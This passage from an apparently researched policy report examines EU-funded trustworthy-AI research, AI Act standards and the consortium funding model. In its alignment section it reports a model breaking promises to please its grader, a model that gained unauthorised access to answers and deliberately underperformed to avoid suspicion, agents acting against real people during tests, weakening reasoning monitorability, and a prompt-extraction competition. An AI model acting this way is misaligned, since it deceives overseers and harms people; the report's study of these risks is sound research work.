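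The EU also funds two schemes that connect experts with standards work. HSbooster.eu gives project teams advice from people who know the standards system. StandICT.eu, a coordination and support action, pays experts known as fellows to work on digital standards.

StandICT.eu provides the clearest link between framework-programme money and the AI standards. For the draft on logging, StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists five fellows, including three chairs or convenors, who lead such work. StandICT.eu also lists two of these leaders for the draft on transparency, and three convenors for the draft on accuracy, two of whom also worked on logging. The three drafts therefore involve six fellows, four of them in leading roles. In StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024), one fellow reported contributing to the working draft that went to national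 experts in November 2024.

These lists show who took part, but not which passages they wrote or whether they used results from a research project. They also don't give the size of each fellow's grant. It is unclear how much of the work depended on the grants, because some convenors might have done the same work at their employers' expense.

Many projects promise to work on standards themselves. According to CORDIS, the partners of AITHENA, a project on trustworthy AI for driving, had to submit initial and updated plans for communication and standardisation and a report on their activities. The list of deliverables does not name a standard to which they contributed. The partners of GuardAI, a project on robust AI for small devices in safety-critical settings, produced a *Review of EU and international standards* (2026). Such a review brings knowledge from standards committees to the project,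 which can help researchers design systems that companies will be able to sell, but it does not bring the project's knowledge to the committees.

### Looking for research in the drafts

CEN's draft on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework*, sets out what an AI system must record so that people can later reconstruct how it was working. The developer assesses what could go wrong and then decides how detailed the logs need to be. If the harm could be irreversible, the developer must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause.

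The draft relies on laws and other standards. Its three binding references are to standards on quality management, logging and risk management, and it gives sources for 21 of the 26 terms it defines.

| Source of the definition | Terms |
|---|---|
| AI Act | 11 |
| Other standards, including drafts | 9 |
| Another EU regulation | 1 |
| No source given | 5 |

None of the definitions cites a research project or a scientific paper. A paper could still appear in the bibliography, but entries there impose no requirements.

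Robustness would be a better test than logging, which few of the funded projects studied. Both ELSA and FUN2MODEL worked on robustness, but JTC 21 has barely started on a separate standard for it. In May 2025, the committee planned to cover accuracy and robustness together, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a record from the German standards body DIN. The committee later split them, and DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both standards.

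The committee had trouble finding specialists. *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, an undated appeal from StandICT.eu, says "we are urgently looking for experts" on both subjects. It refers to the Commission's 2023 request, so ELSA must already have been running when it was written. Europe had researchers who could prove properties of neural networks, but too few of them took part in the committee's work.

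JTC 21 has an older document on robustness, CEN's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), which is the European edition of a 2021 report from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. ELSA began in 2022 and PREMAP dates from 2024, so neither can have influenced the 2021 report, though earlier EU-funded work might have. A companion document on using formal methods to prove robustness is closer to FUN2MODEL's research. BSI's *PWI NWIP adoption of ISO/IEC 24029-2*, a proposal that the British standards body opened for comment, would make the companion document a European one too. The shared subject is weak evidence of EU influence, because many funders around the world paid for research on formal verification.

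The June 2026 draft on cybersecurity is the best place to look next for evidence of influence. According to DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, the draft covers adversarial examples and gives objective criteria for whether a defence is adequate. ELSA's members developed tools for detecting when an attack test has failed, so a clause requiring such checks would be a plausible sign of their influence.

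The research may have influenced standards even without traceable links. Experts may carry ideas from a project into a meeting without naming the project, and CEN sells drafts and finished standards instead of publishing them freely. But researchers who say their project "contributed to standardisation" should be able to name the document, and preferably the clause.

### Where the standards stand in late 2026

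By July 2026 JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was working on another 35, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Many of them are background reports or cover subjects outside the Act's main duties, such as the skills of professional AI ethicists. The main standards for high-risk systems are at very different stages.

| Subject | Latest known stage |
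|---|---|
| Quality management | Published in July 2026, cited in the Official Journal in October |
| Logging | Submitted to the enquiry in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Draft issued in June 2026 |
| Risk management, transparency, human oversight, bias, data quality | In development in July 2026 |
| Accuracy, robustness | Separate projects started in August 2026 |

The first standard for the AI Act was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. It covers how a company organises its work and does not specify how accurate or robust a model has to be. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and it gained legal effect on 14 October.

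The standards were originally due in August 2025. When it became clear that they would be late, CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures, which their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the enquiry went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote and leave their comments for the next version. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus.

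The standards were meant to be ready by the last quarter of 2026. The logging standard will probably miss that target, since CEN gives 30 May 2027 as its publication date. If the Commission again needs three months to cite it, companies will have about three months to adapt before the first high-risk duties apply.

A robustness standard could take much longer. The logging standard grew out of the working draft of November 2024, so it will have taken at least 30 months to reach publication. At that pace, a robustness standard begun in August 2026 would appear in February 2029, after all the new deadlines. The experts can reuse earlier text, so they may well finish sooner.

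### What late standards had to do with the postponement

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Lawmakers cited late standards, missing guidance and the slow creation of national authorities, so finishing the standards on time might not have been enough to keep the original date.

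According to ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the Commission first proposed that the duties should apply only once the necessary standards and other support were in place. That would have protected companies from complying without guidance, but it would also have given opponents of the duties a reason to slow down the committee. Parliament and the member states set fixed dates in the final law instead.

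Research gaps were probably not the main cause of the delay. The Joint Research Centre reported in 2024 that experts struggled to agree on which standards to write and what each should cover. Smith describes heated disputes over working methods and participation. More papers on explainability would probably not have settled those arguments, although more robustness specialists might have helped with the robustness standard.

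*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the delay only postpones the problem, because the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. If that is right, finishing the standards will clarify the duties but not lighten them much. The delay also has a lasting effect, because systems already on the market when the duties begin can generally stay there without meeting them unless their design changes significantly. Developers now have longer to release systems under the old rules.

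### Why research results are hard to standardise

Companies and inspectors need to agree on whether a system passes, but robustness research rarely supplies a pass mark. In the verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, the standard image classifier was proven robust to changes of two brightness steps on 66.0% of images, and the more accurate wide classifier on 60.3%. A pass mark of 65% would therefore accept the first and reject the second. If inspectors required protection against changes of eight steps, even the classifier trained for that purpose would fail, with proofs for 35.5% of images. Someone has to choose both the pass mark and the size of change, and values suitable for a photo album would be far too lax for a car.

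The AI Act's standards are also meant to work across many sectors, which makes it difficult to require a specific technique. LORE was designed for data tables, so a standard that also covers medical scans and chatbots could not require it. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) examined 938 tools in an OECD catalogue and found relatively few for explainability and security. It suggests that explaining decisions and defending against attacks often require custom solutions that are hard to generalise. But it found many tools for robustness, so a shortage of tools does not explain why the robustness standard is so late.

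Many results are also immature. Projects in the largest 2021 topic aimed for TRL 4–5, which is early for a method that thousands of companies might have to use. *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026), from the THEMIS 5.0 project, says that research teams spend considerable time demonstrating technology readiness and should perhaps give equal thought to whether their systems are ready for regulation.

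Even a mature method can be finished at the wrong time for standardisation. The first three-year projects from the 2021 call would have ended almost a year before the logging draft reached the enquiry stage. By then their doctoral students might have left, and their grants could no longer pay for travel to meetings. A StandICT.eu fellowship can keep one expert involved, and a workshop agreement can document a method for a committee to use later. However, the partners would need to start writing the agreement well before the grant ends.

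## How far did the funded research overlap with frontier alignment?

EU-funded researchers have worked on only a small part of frontier alignment, mostly where it overlaps with computer security. Members of ELSA studied attacks on language models and helped estimate how much AI strengthens cybercriminals. At least one ERC grant pays for research on how language models work internally. But there is no sign of EU-funded work on whether training teaches models to please whoever scores them, which is now one of the field's central questions.

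### Five questions about frontier models

Developers train current models partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do the task well, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, both kinds of model behave the same way, so developers cannot tell them apart by watching them.

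Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model follows its grader or its developers by changing what it believes each of them wants. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second set reverses these preferences. Both copies then did a coding task in which they had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work. The copy trained on the first set should break the promise more often than the other copy if the model follows its grader, and less often if it follows its developers.

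| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was much more sensitive to the grader. Both versions came from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, so the model OpenAI released may have behaved differently. The tendency grew on some coding and honesty tasks, but not equally on all of them. The group used invented documents because a capable model might disbelieve a strange preference in its instructions, or recognise it as a test and act accordingly.

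People also need to be able to follow what a model is doing. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers often use a second model to monitor that text and the actions. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before release, report that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

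If a model's written reasoning becomes unreliable, researchers can study the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Højmark and colleagues describe evidence that models sometimes reason about their graders without writing that reasoning down. Researchers can recover this unwritten reasoning only from activations.

Supervision is harder when a model is better at a task than the people or programs checking its work, because a flawed grader rewards work that only looks correct. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a model gained unauthorised access to the right answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

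Governments and developers also test whether models have dangerous capabilities. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) describes an experiment, commissioned by the UK institute, on how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents used their internet access to act against real people. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October 2026.

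### Which questions EU-funded researchers worked on

No published count sorts EU-funded projects by these questions, and a keyword search would produce a poor one because "alignment" in EU documents often means compliance with law or ethics. The Commission asked for systems "aligned with rights and obligations" in Europe in the CORDIS call topic on explainable and robust AI. ELSA writes of "alignment with ethical principles" in its agenda. A search would find both phrases, but neither is about what a model has learned to pursue.

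The table is based on ELSA's agenda and reports, papers that acknowledge ELSA's grant, and the project descriptions of two other grants. It adds a sixth question, about hostile instructions, because ELSA's best-known work on language models was on that topic. "Direct" means researchers studied the question in general-purpose language models, and "partial" means they studied a related problem.

| Question | Closest EU-funded work | Overlap |
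|---|---|---|
| Has the model learned to please its grader? | None known | Absent |
| Can people still follow its reasoning? | None known for language models | Absent |
| What happens inside the network? | Control-LM, an ERC grant | Direct |
| Can people supervise a system that outperforms them? | ELSA's research on human oversight | Partial |
| Does the model have dangerous capabilities? | A study of cyberattacks with an ELSA member | Direct, but small |
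| Can the model resist hostile instructions? | ELSA's language-model competition | Direct |

Relevant work may exist even where "None known" appears. ELSA alone has more than 200 papers, and a doctoral student or ERC grant holder may have studied one of these questions under another name. For example, ELSA's coordinator, Mario Fritz, co-authored a 2024 paper on using activations to detect when a language model has drifted from its task. That is close to both monitoring and the study of networks' internals, but it is unclear whether ELSA's grant paid for any of it.

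ELSA's own highlights suggest that frontier questions played a larger part in its policy work than in its research. Angelov lists six papers as examples of research across ELSA's topics. One is about attacks on language models, another is about trade-offs in foundation models and other machine learning, and the other four are about robustness, explanations and privacy. Angelov also lists six policy activities, three of which concern the risks of general-purpose models: a talk, a panel on loss of control and a study of cyber risk. Angelov chose these examples, so they may not be typical of the network.

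ELSA's research on oversight overlaps only partly with frontier alignment because it mostly assumes a supervisor who can judge the output. *ELSA meeting in London yields important results* (Theobald, 2024) reports that ELSA's researchers met in March 2024 and discussed where and how people should intervene in AI systems such as chatbots. ELSA's agenda lists a need for people to understand and evaluate a machine's answer, and includes planned research on the institutions that could make oversight meaningful. Unlike a radiologist who can read the scan, a reviewer who receives 10,000 lines of expert code from an AI agent may have the authority to reject it but no practical way to find the flaw.

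### The 2024 language-model competition

Conventional software keeps commands and data apart. A well-designed database stores a customer's surname as a name even if the word is also a database command. A language model, however, receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents it reads as the same kind of text. ELSA's agenda identifies this lack of separation as the central security problem of language models, because text in an email or web page can act as an instruction.

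*Fundamental Risks in the Current Deployment of General-Purpose AI Models* (Fritz, 2025) describes SEP, a benchmark that measures how well models keep instructions and data apart. Current models did badly, and Fritz writes that it is unclear how developers could impose the separation.

Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, describe a contest that tested a simpler version of the problem. The organisers placed a six-character secret in the instructions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Teams first built defences to stop the models from revealing the secret, then tried to extract other teams' secrets. The organisers wanted to collect data for later research and learn which defences work.

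The organisers also tested whether each defended model could still answer ordinary questions, because a model that refuses every request would never reveal its secret.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Registered teams | 163 |
| Defences submitted | 72, by 39 teams |
| Defences accepted after the usefulness test | 44 |
| Attack conversations | 137,063 |
| Successful conversations | 5,461 (4%) |
| Teams that extracted at least one secret | 35 |
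| Defences that nobody broke | 0 |

The last row matters most because an attacker can keep trying against a defence that stops 96% of attempts, and needs to succeed only once. The defenders also had an unusually easy job, since they knew exactly which six characters to protect. A company that wants its chatbot to avoid harmful advice, or to keep one client's data from another, cannot define what to block nearly as precisely.

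Developers should test models with whole conversations, because a safety test that records the reply to a single message would miss much of the problem. Attackers succeeded in about 3% of conversations where they sent one message, compared with about 11% where they sent four to seven. The rate fell to about 5% in longer conversations, perhaps because many of those attackers were stuck on the hardest defences.

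ELSA, one of several funders of the competition, paid for part of the work and for travel grants. The German research ministry also contributed, and the American grant maker Open Philanthropy paid for the prizes. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports research on threats to humanity's survival, helped with the platform. The competition could probably have run without EU money, though perhaps fewer participants would have attended the conference where the winners presented their methods.

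The organisers published the conversations and the code so that others can run similar competitions. They warn that the dataset covers only attempts to extract secrets, and that many of the attacks and defences work only for six-character strings. The experiment tested whether a model follows its developer's instructions when a hostile user tries to make it stop. It did not test whether a model might abandon those instructions for reasons of its own, which is the central worry in alignment.

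### Estimating how much AI helps cybercriminals

ELSA also lists a study with SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is almost certainly that study. Companies usually test whether a model can perform a dangerous task and add safeguards if it passes a threshold. Murray and colleagues wanted to estimate the damage instead, because a test score does not show how many people would use the ability, or against whom.

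They multiply four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim €50,000. The expected damage is 100 × 10 × 0.02 × €50,000, or €1 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts to 12 and the success rate to 3%, the damage more than doubles to €2.16 million, even though no factor grew by more than half.

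Murray and colleagues built nine such models, covering attacks from simple phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They broke each attack into steps and asked how the attackers' chance of success would change if their AI could solve particular problems in two public cybersecurity benchmarks. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time raised the expected damage.

The reliability of the estimates depends on the judgements behind them. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect in one scenario, a ransomware attack on a smaller company. The group used language models to simulate experts for the other eight scenarios. The models were also used for the ransomware scenario, where their estimates showed a smaller increase in risk and less uncertainty than those of the human experts.

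The method also produced some odd results. In the espionage model, all four factors fell when attackers used AI. Murray and colleagues explain that the language models gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions and hope experts will use them to find where they disagree.

An experiment like the one the UK institute commissioned from RAND gives better evidence, because it measures how people perform with and without AI. But Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic trial of state espionage, and that trials cover only existing models. Their method can at least give a rough estimate for more capable models.

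The framework programmes deserve little of the credit for the uplift study. Of the 20 authors, only Fritz acknowledges support from ELSA, and that support was partial. The others include employees of SaferAI, RAND and Cisco, and SaferAI's staff led the work. An ELSA member took part in the study, but calling it "ELSA's uplift study" would overstate ELSA's role.

### Advice to the AI Office

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Fritz spoke at one of its workshops on evaluating models that pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The talk was mostly about cybersecurity. Fritz argued that officials should not rely on a fixed set of secret test questions, which would become the "root password to AI safety". If the questions leaked, a developer could train a model to pass without making it any safer.

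Fritz recommended tests that change and adapt, as human security testers do, and checks for models that have learned the test itself. Højmark and colleagues raise a similar concern. A model that has memorised the questions and a model that infers what its examiners want can both pass without being safe. Changing the questions helps only with memorisation, since a model that can infer what examiners want can apply that inference to new questions.

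Angelov also lists a panel on "Loss of Control" at an AI Office workshop on best practices for evaluating systemic risk. Irregular's *Pattern Labs cybersecurity talk at AI evaluations session of EU AI office* (2025) describes what was probably the same event, held in Brussels on 28 April 2025 with participants from more than 50 organisations. Loss of control is the closest EU policy comes to frontier alignment. But the panel's title does not show what ELSA's members argued, and their influence on the result would be hard to isolate with so many organisations present.

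The Commission also works on the subject through its own staff. Its Joint Research Centre (JRC), working without a consortium grant, analysed safety benchmarks for systemic risks, including loss of control, and found the benchmarks still in development. It suggested combining them with capability tests and keeping the most expensive evaluations for a smaller group of models.

### Language models' inner workings and human values

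ERC grants have supported research closer to the core of alignment. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel, an associated country, leads Control-LM, a grant to study how language models work internally and use that knowledge to control their behaviour. This work directly overlaps with the third question in the table. LORE and similar methods can identify which details of an application would have changed a bank's decision, while researchers like Belinkov look for the parts of the network that produced an answer, which could in principle reveal a hidden motive behind the answer.

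VALAWAI, a Horizon Europe project on "value-aware" AI, is less closely related to alignment than it sounds. Its partners, led by Spain's national research council, CSIC, want AI systems to recognise the values at stake in a decision, with applications in social media, social robots and medicine. For example, a medical program might recognise that a treatment would prolong a patient's life but conflict with their wish to stay at home.

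VALAWAI's work overlaps partly with frontier alignment. Recognising values is a useful ability that alignment researchers also want models to have, but it is harder to get a model to act on what it recognises. In the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, the late version of o3 sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its reasoning and still broke its promise, even though it would have passed a test of whether it could recognise that honesty was at stake.

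### Why so little of the work was on alignment

The overlap may have been limited partly because funding calls tied research to particular sectors. The topic on explainable and robust AI required expertise in sector-specific uses, and ELSA's six benchmark uses included health, autonomous driving and robotics. A hospital partner wants to know whether a diagnostic program works on its patients, and has little reason to study whether a chatbot tailors its answers to get a grader's approval.

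Although the wording of the calls discouraged alignment research, it did not rule it out. The same call topic mainly emphasised foundational research and general methods. The Commission suggested reinforcement learning as a way to make AI more robust, so a consortium could have proposed studying whether it also causes models to learn unwanted behaviour. ELSA's sector focus did not prevent it from working on language models either, since cybersecurity was one of its six use cases.

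Control-LM somewhat supports this explanation. ERC applicants choose their own subject, and in this case a researcher proposed work on the internals of language models. But a single grant is weak evidence, and the ERC has funded many AI projects with no connection to alignment.

Limited access to frontier models is a better explanation for some gaps than for others.

| Research | Access that the researchers needed |
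|---|---|
| ELSA's competition | One open model and one that anyone could pay to use |
| Murray and colleagues | Public benchmarks and expert judgement |
| Taylor and colleagues | Models that developers had not yet released |
| Højmark and colleagues | Versions of o3 from different stages of training |

The competition was cheap to run, as the 163 teams each received $20 of credit for using the models, $3,260 in total. But no university could have bought the versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied, and several of Højmark's co-authors work at OpenAI. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), has a similar concern about defence, and argues that organisations in the EU need access to AI models and should also develop their own.

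Access cannot explain the whole gap, because Højmark and colleagues also studied an open model, gpt-oss-120b. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary version and 86 in a version that had learned to cheat on tests. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, a year before ELSA ended. A well-equipped European group could have done a similar experiment in that time, although training a model of that size would have taken far more computing power than most of ELSA's research.

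The expert group's 2019 guidelines may also have narrowed the field. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, said that the group dropped a passage on longer-term risk before publication. The Commission describes the change as a revision. Metzinger had argued for firmer limits on AI and was unhappy with the final text, so his account gives one side of a dispute.

The guidelines' seven requirements covered robustness, privacy and oversight, but not the goals a model learns. ELSA's structure followed the requirements closely. Two of its three "grand challenges", technical robustness and safety, and human agency and oversight, are named after requirements. The third is about privacy in collaborative learning.

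Still, researchers could go beyond the list when they wanted to. The guidelines have no requirement about hostile text in emails, but ELSA made this one of the main subjects of its work on language models. Its members came largely from security, privacy and mathematical verification, and they studied the frontier problems that most resembled problems they already knew. Their expertise probably influenced their choice of topics more than the guidelines did, although a call built on the guidelines attracts experts in the subjects the guidelines name.

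Timing also affected the overlap. ELSA began in September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so its members planned their research before language models became widely used.

### The case for putting present harms first

ELSA's agenda of August 2023 mentions a wider debate about AI alignment and artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks). It says these subjects "also deserve attention" but limits itself to the "imminent risks" of current technology.

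There were good reasons for that choice. Companies were already connecting language models to search engines and office software with millions of users, and ELSA's researchers had shown that attackers could exploit this. People were also losing loans, jobs or benefits because of automated decisions that nobody could explain to them. Researchers could measure these harms and test remedies. In 2023 they had much less evidence about models that pursue the wrong goals, and most of it came from small experiments and theory.

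Fritz gives another argument for the kind of research ELSA did. A mathematical guarantee of privacy or robustness stays true whatever attackers invent later, whereas a test result may be out of date when the next model appears. Work on such guarantees also suits universities, which employ many mathematicians but cannot match large companies' computing budgets.

The two priorities also compete less than people debating them suggest. An AI agent that obeys instructions hidden in a web page is already a danger to its user, and would be a greater danger if it ran a company's servers. A way to separate instructions from data would help in both cases.

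But the distinction between present and future harms has become much weaker since 2023. The incident that made the UK institute pause its tests involved real people, and Højmark and colleagues found reward-seeking in versions of a model that OpenAI released in 2025. Research takes years, so a funder that waits until a harm is common will have few results when it needs them.

ELSA's choice was sensible for a single network with about €10 million, but it is harder to defend for the framework programmes as a whole. If they spent between €200 million and €600 million on trustworthy AI, 5% would have been €10–30 million, enough for one to three alignment networks of ELSA's size, with the other 95% still available for work on present harms.

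### From trustworthy AI to frontier AI

The Commission now mentions the newest models directly in its calls. In the topic on explainable and robust AI, it described the trustworthiness of generative systems as an unresolved scientific problem and acknowledged that they sometimes invent facts. The November 2026 call on "frontier AI with safety by design" gives alignment researchers their clearest opportunity so far to apply for collaborative funding.

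Most of the new activity aims to build frontier models rather than make them safer. The Commission announced the European Frontier AI Initiative in October 2025 and launched it in Berlin the following month. According to the European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*, the initiative aims to improve the EU's competitiveness, sovereignty and security in "trustworthy frontier AI". The expert forum, which first met in April 2026, was mainly for developers, investors and industrial companies, though other experts could apply. Angelov lists the initiative among ELSA's advisory roles, so some safety researchers advise it.

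The Commission also held a competition for a single project to train a very large model. Its *Turning strategy into action* (2026) presents the competition as a way to close a "strategic gap" in high-end AI. The winner was EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The consortium is to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages.

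Other funding follows the same pattern. Euresearch's *Topic Preview* (2026) lists a €15 million Horizon Europe grant, with a February 2027 deadline, for methods of scaling up high-performance models. Alongside the framework programmes, European governments and companies plan to open the European Future AI Lab in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. That is well above even the highest estimate of what Horizon 2020 and Horizon Europe have spent on trustworthy AI. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), presents the lab as a way to advance European research on "sovereign" AI.

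In September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also called for "pacing" the development of frontier models (Euronews, *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). Pacing conflicts with catching up, unless the EU wants to slow the leading companies while it builds its own models.

The ERC plans a separate panel on the fundamentals of AI because AI proposals have become a significant share of those its computer science panel receives. Independent researchers may benefit, since their alignment proposals would go to reviewers who specialise in AI, although they would still compete with every other kind of AI research.

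EUROPA could also give more researchers access to earlier versions of a model. Højmark and colleagues could compare early and late versions of o3 only because OpenAI took part in the study. If EUROPA's partners publish versions of their model from different stages of training, any group with enough computing power could look for the same tendency. The Commission has promised that the model will be openly available, but its announcement does not cover the earlier versions that such an experiment would need.

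## What does the consortium model reward?

The consortium model rewards groups that follow a topic's wording closely, bring in many kinds of partner and promise work they are sure they can deliver. A good research idea is necessary but seldom enough. In 2024, 131 consortia applied under the topic "Explainable and Robust AI", and only proposals with full marks on every criterion won.

### Writing the topic, and writing to it

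Commission officials draft the topics, other departments comment, and representatives of the member states discuss the drafts and vote on the work programme. For AI, officials also consult the AI, Data and Robotics Association. An organisation that joins the association, contributes to its roadmaps and follows the drafts can look for partners months before a call opens. A researcher outside these circles may first see the topics when other groups are already writing their proposals.

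Once the call text is final, applicants gain by matching it. AIXPERT and RobustifAI, two projects funded under the 2024 call, matched its text closely.

| What the Commission asked for or suggested | What the winners offered |
|---|---|
| Cooperation with Canada and India | AIXPERT has a participant in Toronto, and RobustifAI began with one in Kanpur |
| Input to an open innovation competition | RobustifAI's partners promise to contribute to AI-BOOST, a project on AI challenges |
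| Neurosymbolic methods | RobustifAI's partners plan to combine neural models with symbolic techniques |
| Expertise in sector-specific uses | AIXPERT's partners plan pilots in healthcare, recruitment, manufacturing, educational robotics and the creative industries |

The details of AIXPERT come from CORDIS's *Building trustworthy, explainable and accountable AI across models*, and those of RobustifAI come from its CORDIS entry. The partners may have wanted to do much of this anyway, but a group with an equally good method and no Canadian or Indian colleagues had a reason to look for some.

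### Three marks out of five

Outside experts give each proposal 0 to 5 points, in half-point steps, on three criteria. A proposal for a research and innovation action needs at least 3 points on each criterion and at least 10 in total.

| Criterion | What the experts assess | What an applicant gains by adding |
|---|---|---|
| Excellence | Objectives, methods and progress beyond existing research | An ambitious aim with early results that make it believable |
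| Impact | Whether the results will lead to the outcomes in the topic, and the plans for spreading and using them | Pilots, named users and a partner for communication |
| Implementation | The work plan, the resources and the partners' skills | An experienced coordinator and an obvious expert for each task |

Two-thirds of the marks are therefore for criteria other than scientific quality. A proposal with 5 for excellence and 4 on each of the other two criteria scores 13 and ranks below one with 4.5 on all three, which scores 13.5. In innovation actions, impact counts one and a half times in the ranking, so excellence makes up an even smaller share of the score.

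The 2024 results, which Ideal-ist reproduces on its page for the topic, show what happens when many good proposals compete for little money.

| Total score | Proposals |
|---|---|
| 14 to 15 | 14 |
| 13 to 13.5 | 20 |
| 10 to 12.5 | 58 |
| Below the threshold, or ineligible | 39 |

The Commission chose three proposals for funding and put one on a reserve list. The cutoff was 15 out of 15, so ten consortia that scored at least 14 did not make the reserve list. A proposal that lost half a point missed the cutoff, whether it lost it on the communication plan or the method.

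With a cutoff that high, luck matters a great deal. Suppose a strong proposal has an 80% chance of full marks on each of the three criteria. If the marks are independent, its chance of a perfect total is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Independent observers rated the evaluation "very good" and found it fair, but they were judging the procedure, and even a scrupulous panel can't reliably separate a 15 from a 14.5.

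The cutoff also favours caution. Reviewers take off marks for weaknesses, and a risky idea has the obvious weakness that it might not work. Applicants do better with an idea that sounds new but for which they already have results.

### What the partners bring

A consortium must legally include at least three independent organisations from three countries, at least one of which must be a member state. Winning consortia are usually much bigger. CORDIS lists a coordinator and 16 participants for AIXPERT. RobustifAI started with 18 partners, according to TU Wien Informatics: seven universities, two research organisations, five small firms and four large ones.

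Each extra partner can answer a likely criticism. A hospital provides patients for a pilot, a large manufacturer makes later use more believable, and a small firm supports the Commission's aims for smaller businesses. Some partners work mainly on impact. In AIXPERT, Martel leads communication and exploitation, which means getting results used (Martel, 2025).

A large consortium leaves each member with little funding. The Commission planned €7.5 million per project under this topic, according to Dham in *Explainable & Robust AI*. An equal split among 17 organisations would give each about €441,000, or €147,000 a year for three years. The Commission uses €5,500 a month as a typical cost of research staff, so each share would pay for roughly two people. One laboratory with the whole sum could employ about 38 people for the same period, but it could not apply on its own.

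The European Commission's interim evaluation of Horizon Europe found that coordinators typically spent 36 to 45 working days on a proposal with 2 to 14 partners and 46 to 55 days on one with 15 to 30. The coordinator's effort was more closely linked to the size of the consortium than to the size of the grant or the length of the project.

About 17% of the applicants surveyed had used a consultancy to help with their proposal, at a median fee of €7,500 for consortia. Some had also agreed to a success fee of 3% to 7% of the project budget. Consultants had worked on 27% of the proposals that passed the quality threshold and 25% of those that failed, so they seem to make little difference to whether a proposal passes the threshold. But a few applicants complained that the system favoured organisations that could afford consultants.

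### Promising what can be delivered

A consortium lists its deliverables before it has done the research. One that wants to help doctors notice when a diagnostic program is wrong could promise software that measurably improves their decisions by month 24, or a report on explanation methods for doctors. The software would be more valuable but might not work, while the report will be ready on time whatever the researchers discover.

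Reviewers compare the results with the work described in the grant agreement, so partners gain by describing work they control. Reports, workshops and prototypes are safe choices. Paperwork can grow long when it counts as delivery. The auditors cite a project that produced a 117-page plan for using its results but led to no product.

A consortium can change direction, but doing so takes effort. If a new model makes a planned method obsolete in the tenth month, the partners have to agree on a new plan and, if the change is significant, ask the funding agency to amend the grant agreement. A group of 17 will often find it easier to finish the old work and do the new work under another grant.

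Deliverables do help get public handbooks and datasets made. These take weeks of dull work that brings academics little credit, and without a contractual deadline many would write their next paper instead.

The administrative burden is harder to judge. In the European Commission's survey, the typical project participant reported spending 6% to 10% of the budget on administration, and the typical coordinator 11% to 15%. These shares include accounting and management that any project would need. Of more than 6,000 participants, 52% agreed that the reporting took a reasonable effort and 14% disagreed. Some critics said there were too many deliverables, and one described a type of document that researchers mostly "copy paste".

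### From first draft to project start

The history of "Explainable and Robust AI" shows how long the process takes. The Commission must have drafted the first version during 2022, probably before ChatGPT came out that November. The text mentioned transformers but not generative AI or foundation models.

| Date | Step | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2022 | The first version is public, with a budget of €30 million | ChatGPT is 12 days old |
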